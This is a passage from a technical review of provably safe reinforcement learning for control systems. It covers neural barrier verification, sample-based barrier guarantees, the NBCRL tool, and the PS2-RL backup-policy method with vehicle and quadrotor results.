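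A loss of zero proves the conditions only at the sampled states, so they can still fail between grid points. In this example, no state in the sampled area is more than about 0.025 from a grid point. If ḣ is at least 0.1 at every sample near the boundary and changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, it cannot become negative between those samples. But this check requires knowing the bound of 4, and a grid this fine is impractical for systems with many state variables.

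### Checking between the samples

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues pass the trained networks to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds a state where a condition fails or proves that no such state exists. This takes a lot of computation, which Wang notes has restricted such checks to very simple networks, in a Delft master's thesis titled *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

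Wang divides the state space into boxes instead. For each box, bound propagation tracks the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to compute lower and upper bounds on h and its gradient. If the lower bound on the barrier condition is nonnegative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and checks the smaller boxes, a method called branch and bound.

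Splitting helps because the bounds ignore some of the connections between quantities. Take the scalar system ẋ = x + u with u = −1.5x, h = 1 − x² and a barrier gain of 2. The left side of the barrier condition is −2x(x + u) + 2h, which is really 2 − x² and never falls below 1 in the safe region. A program that lets x and u vary independently within their ranges gets a much worse answer:

| Box | Lower bound | Result |
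|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | Passes |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.88 | Passes |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.19 | Passes |

Checking three boxes therefore proves the condition for every x between 0 and 1, and the proof for the negative half is the same. In higher dimensions, the number of boxes can grow as fast as the number of points in a grid, but the program needs small boxes only where the bounds on larger ones are too loose to prove the condition.

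Wang's method also uses the check to guide training, by adding states from boxes that fail to the training data and training the network on them until every box passes. The loss pushes h towards a function that describes the largest possible safe region. In tests on a pendulum and a robot that navigates in a plane, Wang reports a larger certified region than earlier neural barriers achieved.

### A guarantee from recorded transitions

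Both checks need the equations of motion. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recorded transitions and a bound L on how fast the next state can change with the current state and action. A network with the common ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z, is a function made of flat pieces. The method computes those pieces directly by optimisation instead of training a network by gradient descent.

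For a system with two state variables, the sampled states become the corners of triangles that cover the constraint set, and h is linear on each triangle. At every corner x, the recorded next state must satisfy

h(x⁺) > γᵢh(x) + bLcᵢ

Here x⁺ is the next state, b is the steepest slope of h, and cᵢ is the longest side of triangle i. γᵢ ≥ 0 corresponds to 1 − η and can differ between triangles. The last term accounts for unsampled states. Inside a triangle, h(x) is a weighted average of its values at the corners, and the next value of h differs from the same weighted average of the corners' next values by at most bLcᵢ. So if the condition holds at the corners, it holds throughout the triangle.

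The program must find h and the numbers γᵢ together, and their product makes the problem nonconvex. The method improves both in small steps. In each step, it replaces the product of the two changes with half the sum of their squares, which is never smaller. Each step is then a convex problem whose solution also satisfies the original condition. As with the alternating SOS searches, the result is only a local optimum.

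All the tested systems have two state variables, and the only one with a control input is linear:

| System | Recorded transitions | Steps to a valid barrier | Further steps to enlarge the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 441 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear, no input | 10,201 | 12 | 66 |
| Linear, one input | 9,261 | 10 | 13 |

A step took between 1 and 110 seconds. For the system with an input, the region came close to the largest possible one.

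The error term makes the method cautious near the boundary. In the nonlinear test, the samples are 0.02 apart and L is 4.05, so Lc is about 0.11. From every safe corner, the next state must land at least that far inside the boundary, in an area only 2 units wide, so a region whose boundary states stay on the boundary can never pass. Strong and colleagues expect to need dense samples only in some places, but when they had the program place the samples for the linear system without an input, it used 453 transitions, slightly more than the uniform grid. Standard methods for building the triangles also struggle above six dimensions, although recent ones can handle 17.

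The theorem as printed also has a gap at the edge of the sampled area. The proof assumes that the barrier's slope is at most b everywhere, but the barrier is a negative constant outside the area and can drop suddenly at the edge. Suppose x⁺ = 1.2 sin(πx), the permitted states lie between −1 and 1, and the samples are −1, 0 and 1. All three samples move to zero. With h = 1 everywhere in the area, the slope b is zero, the error term vanishes, and every condition holds for γ = 0.5. But a state at 0.5 moves to 1.2, which is outside the permitted range. Requiring h to equal the negative outside constant at the corners on the edge closes the gap. The two linear tests are unaffected because, with linear dynamics, the next state of an interior point is a weighted average of the corners' next states.

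### Barriers for states and actions

A filter with an ordinary barrier needs a model while it runs to predict how an action changes h. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) remove this requirement in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, which extends their earlier state-action barrier Q(x, u) to systems without a model. The filter accepts an action if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, so it never has to predict the next state.

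One way to learn Q is with RL. If h₀(x) is the margin to the constraint, such as the distance to a wall, the ideal Q obeys

Q(x, u) = min{h₀(x), max over u′ of Q(x⁺, u′)}

This Q is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the machine applies u now and then acts as safely as possible. For the braking car 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s, Q is 1.2 m for coasting and 2.0 m for full braking.

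The equation has other solutions too. A network that returns −1,000 for every state and action satisfies it but forbids everything. He and colleagues therefore add a loss term that pushes Q upwards, towards the solution with the largest safe region. If the push is too strong, the network may accept unsafe actions, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee for a barrier learned this way. A guarantee is possible if the learner starts from an expert policy already known to be safe and the learning error has a known bound. The filter tightens its constraints to allow for that error. In simulations of vehicle control, the framework kept to the constraints and did its task better than model-based methods and reward shaping.

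### Proofs about the learned policy

A barrier used in a filter has to work with any policy. Once training is over, it is enough to prove that the final policy is safe, and the machine then needs no filter.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, do this for a network that steers a spacecraft. They train a second network V with three properties:

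- V is at most β at every starting state;
- V is at least α at every unsafe state, with α > β;
- from every state with V ≤ β outside the goal, V falls by at least ε in one step.

The spacecraft can never reach an unsafe state, because V starts at or below β and only falls. It is also guaranteed to reach the goal, and does so within 100 steps if V is never negative, β = 10 and ε = 0.1. With V, a neural network verifier has to examine only a single step, whereas a proof without V would have to cover all those steps, with a copy of the network for each one.

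Even so, verifying such networks is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so the networks have to stay small. Mandal and colleagues simplify the task by fixing the value of V in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, so the network has to learn only the states in between. They also split a large problem into a sequence of certificates. They obtained verified certificates that the spacecraft reaches its destination and obeys a nonlinear speed limit.

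SOS programming can prove a neural policy safe if a polynomial stands in for the network. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, built a tool called NBCRL around this idea. It works in a loop:

1. Deep RL trains a policy network for the task.
2. The program finds a polynomial p(x) and an error bound ε such that the network's action always lies within ε of p(x).
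3. An SOS program looks for a barrier certificate that covers every action in this band.
4. If it finds one, the policy is provably safe. If not, the failed certificate becomes a penalty in the reward, and training resumes.

For example, suppose the trained policy for the scalar system is u = −2 tanh x, where tanh is an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Between −1 and 1, this action stays within 0.12 of −1.63x. At x = 1 the state's velocity is therefore at most 1 − 1.63 + 0.12 = −0.51, which points inwards, and h = 1 − x² is a valid certificate. The proof replaces the tanh with −1.63x plus a bounded error, which enters the SOS program as one more variable, as a bounded disturbance would.

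If the policy is half as strong, u = −tanh x, the state at x = 1 moves outwards and h falls at a rate of 0.48. No smaller interval would work either, since tanh x is less than x for every positive x. A penalty on this shortfall encourages stronger action near the boundary, even if the task reward does not. A penalty in the reward works with any network and any RL algorithm, unlike the joint method of Wang, Zhan and colleagues, which also learned from failed proofs.

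Zhao, Ren and colleagues report gains in efficiency and scalability on nonlinear systems with up to 12 dimensions. This is plausible for polynomials of low degree, since a degree-four condition in 12 state variables and one error variable needs a matrix with 105 rows. The method is limited by the quality of the enclosure and the number of actions. A network that changes sharply needs a polynomial of high degree or a wide error band, and a wide band can make the proof fail even when the policy is safe. The loop also gives no protection during training, because only the last policy is proven safe.

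### Backup policies

A backup policy can protect an unproven policy without a formula for the whole safe region. The safe region C, as in the filter of Chun and colleagues, contains every state from which the backup policy safely reaches a small base set B within time T. A simple base controller provably keeps the system in B. The computer tests a state by simulating the backup policy from it.

The region is safe by construction, since the backup policy keeps the system in it. A filter still has to decide which other actions are acceptable. Let x_τ be the state that the backup policy would reach from x after τ seconds, and let h₀ again be the margin to the constraint. For every τ between 0 and T, the filter requires

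∇h₀(x_τ)·[S_τ(f(x) + g(x)u) − f_b(x_τ)] + α(h₀(x_τ)) ≥ 0

The matrix S_τ describes how much x_τ changes with the starting state, and f_b is the motion under the backup policy. The first term is the rate at which the predicted margin at a fixed clock time changes if the machine applies u now. One more constraint of this kind keeps the end of the predicted path in B. All these constraints are linear in u, so the filter is still a QP.

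This program always has a solution inside C, because the backup policy's own action satisfies it. Applying that action carries out the first instant of the predicted manoeuvre and leaves the forecast for every later moment unchanged. The first term is then zero, which leaves α(h₀(x_τ)) ≥ 0, and this is true because the predicted path breaks no constraint. The constraint for the end of the path holds because the base controller does not let the margin of B shrink. The backup policy also never commands more than the motors can deliver. The program therefore needs no slack variable.

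The braking car makes a good check. Let the backup policy be full braking at a = 4 m/s² and use plain distance as h₀, which failed as an ordinary barrier because the brakes do not appear in its first derivative. Here they do appear, since braking now changes the distance later. With a gain of 1, the constraint becomes

u ≥ a − d_τ/τ

where d_τ is the predicted distance after τ seconds. From 10 m and 8 m/s, the car would stop after 2 seconds:

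| Look-ahead τ | Predicted distance | Braking must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.5 m | −9 m/s² |
| 1 s | 4 m | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 2 m | 3 m/s² |

The strictest requirement is 3 m/s², the same value the hand-derived barrier d − v²/(2a) gave. The filter computed it by simulating the brakes.

### PS2-RL: learning the backup policy

The size of C depends on the backup policy. A longer horizon T also enlarges C but adds constraints. For the backup policy, engineers usually choose a linear controller that works well near the base set but recovers from few states farther away. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, a two-phase method that learns the backup policy instead.

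In the first phase, an RL algorithm trains the backup policy in simulation. An episode ends when the system enters B or breaks a constraint. The return is β^N if the system reaches B safely after N steps and zero otherwise, with a discount β just below 1. The best policy therefore reaches B in as few steps as possible from every state where it can do so safely, which also makes C as large as possible for any horizon.

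An imperfect network may have to trade one of these aims against the other. With β = 0.92, the setting for the wheeled vehicle in their first test, cutting an arrival from 10 steps to 5 raises the value by 0.22. Rescuing a state that needs 20 steps, the full horizon, raises it by only 0.19, even though only this second change enlarges C.

Nobody has to verify this network, because if it recovers badly from some state, the simulation shows that the state is outside C. Poor training therefore makes the region smaller but not unsafe. Only the base set needs a certificate. Yun and colleagues prove that a small enough ellipsoid around a resting point, with a linear controller inside it, always works as a base set. For the tests, they calculated the ellipsoid's maximum size from the motor limits. The theorem also requires the ellipsoid to be small enough that the nonlinear terms don't invalidate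 the guarantee, which an SOS program could check for the smaller of their systems.

The second phase freezes the backup policy and trains the task policy with soft actor-critic. A differentiable QP projects each proposed action onto the constraints, and the learner updates the policy using gradients through this projection. If each run starts in C, the policy is safe from the first episode of this phase, whatever action the network outputs.

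The theorem assumes that the constraints hold for every τ, but the program checks them at a finite number of moments and relies on a fast enough control rate. The method also needs S_τ, so the predicted path must vary smoothly with the starting state. The backup policy switches from the learned network to the linear controller on entering B, where the two may output different actions, so an implementation has to account for a possible jump in the backup action.

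### Lane keeping and a quadrotor loop

Both tests ask the policy to follow a path that leaves the permitted area, so a good policy has to go up to the limit and no further. In the first, a wheeled vehicle with three state variables (lateral position, speed and heading) has to follow a wave that extends 2.5 m to either side, in a lane that allows 1.8 m. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop with a full flip. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling.

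The baselines include SAC with low and high penalties for violations, SAC with an adjustable penalty, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost. *CBF-RL* keeps its filter on during the tests, with an SOS barrier for the vehicle and a high-order barrier for the quadrotor. Model predictive shielding (MPS) switches to a backup policy whenever a proposed action would make recovery impossible. Yun and colleagues also ran PS2-RL with a conventional backup policy. The reward is the negative of a weighted tracking error, but they report the errors themselves. The errors below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the safety figures cover 10,000 episodes from ten training runs.

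| Method | Vehicle: lateral error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC, adjustable penalty | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| *CBF-RL* with filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
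| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, conventional backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

For comparison, a vehicle that drove straight down the middle of the lane would have a lateral error of 1.77 m, and one that followed the wave exactly but stopped at the limit would have an error of 0.35 m. PS2-RL comes fairly close to the second figure, while the policy behind the SOS barrier did hardly better than driving straight. This shows how much a small certified region can worsen tracking, although a single barrier in a single experiment does not show that SOS barriers must be so restrictive. On the quadrotor task, hovering at the centre of the loop would give an error of 1.5 m, and *CBF-RL*, MPS, CPO and SAC with an adjustable penalty all did worse. *CBF-RL* was at a particular disadvantage because its high-order condition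 could use only the quadrotor's thrust and not its rotation.

The learned backup policy accounts for much of the gain. For the vehicle, it raised the share of sampled states with a safe recovery from 23% to 33%. In a separate test with a longer horizon, the learned region covered 98% of the largest possible one, which Yun and colleagues computed on a grid for one speed. For the quadrotor, the share of states with a safe recovery rose from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% for states just below the ceiling. The quadrotor figures cover only states near the path of an earlier policy trained without regard to safety, because a ten-dimensional space is too large to cover with a grid.

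Training through the projection also improved tracking. When the projection was added only after training, the quadrotor stayed safe in every episode but tracked its path 41 to 45% worse. The policy trained through the projection had no safe episodes once the projection was removed, so it depends completely on its filter. Guerrier and colleagues found the same dependence with their filter.

The computation is modest for an offline method. On one graphics processor, training the vehicle's backup policy took 14 minutes and its task policy 4.4 hours. For the quadrotor, these took 40 minutes and 12.8 hours. A decision takes 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the quadrotor, whose control step is 20 ms. With two walls as well as the ceiling, the QP had 312 constraints instead of 110, but a decision still took only 0.82 ms, and all 10,000 episodes were again safe.

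All of these results come from simulations with known, deterministic equations of motion. The guarantee requires those equations because the filter uses them to predict the backup manoeuvre up to two seconds ahead. An unmodelled gust or a heavier load would make the whole predicted path wrong, and the error can grow along the way. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. The backup policy also breaks constraints many times during its own training, as did the quadrotor policy used to start the second phase. For a machine that has to learn in the real world, those stages must happen in a simulator accurate enough for the guarantee to carry over.

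### Proofs, assumptions and size

| Method | What it proves | What must be known beforehand | Largest system shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural barrier from samples (Strong and colleagues) | Every state in the region has an action that keeps the system inside, with the correction at the edge | A bound on how fast the dynamics vary, and dense samples of transitions | 2 state variables |
| SOS check of a neural policy (NBCRL) | This one policy never reaches an unsafe state | Equations of motion that an SOS program can handle, and a tight polynomial enclosure of the policy | 12 state variables |
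| Learned backup policy (PS2-RL) | Any policy behind the projection stays safe if it starts in the region | Exact deterministic equations and a certified base set | 10 state variables |

None of these systems has more state variables than the 13-state quadrotor that Dai and colleagues certified with SOS programming alone. They built their region from two quadratic functions, however, while the region in PS2-RL can take whatever shape the backup policy gives it. The computation PS2-RL needs for its forecast grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the size of a grid or of the matrices in an SOS program of fixed high degree. The method therefore seems feasible for much larger systems, though nobody has demonstrated it on one.

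NBCRL suits a policy that needs no more training, because any further training invalidates its proof. PS2-RL lets the task policy keep learning, and a new task needs no new proof as long as the machine and its constraints stay the same. If the equations of motion are unknown, only the sampled barrier still offers a guarantee, and so far only in two dimensions.
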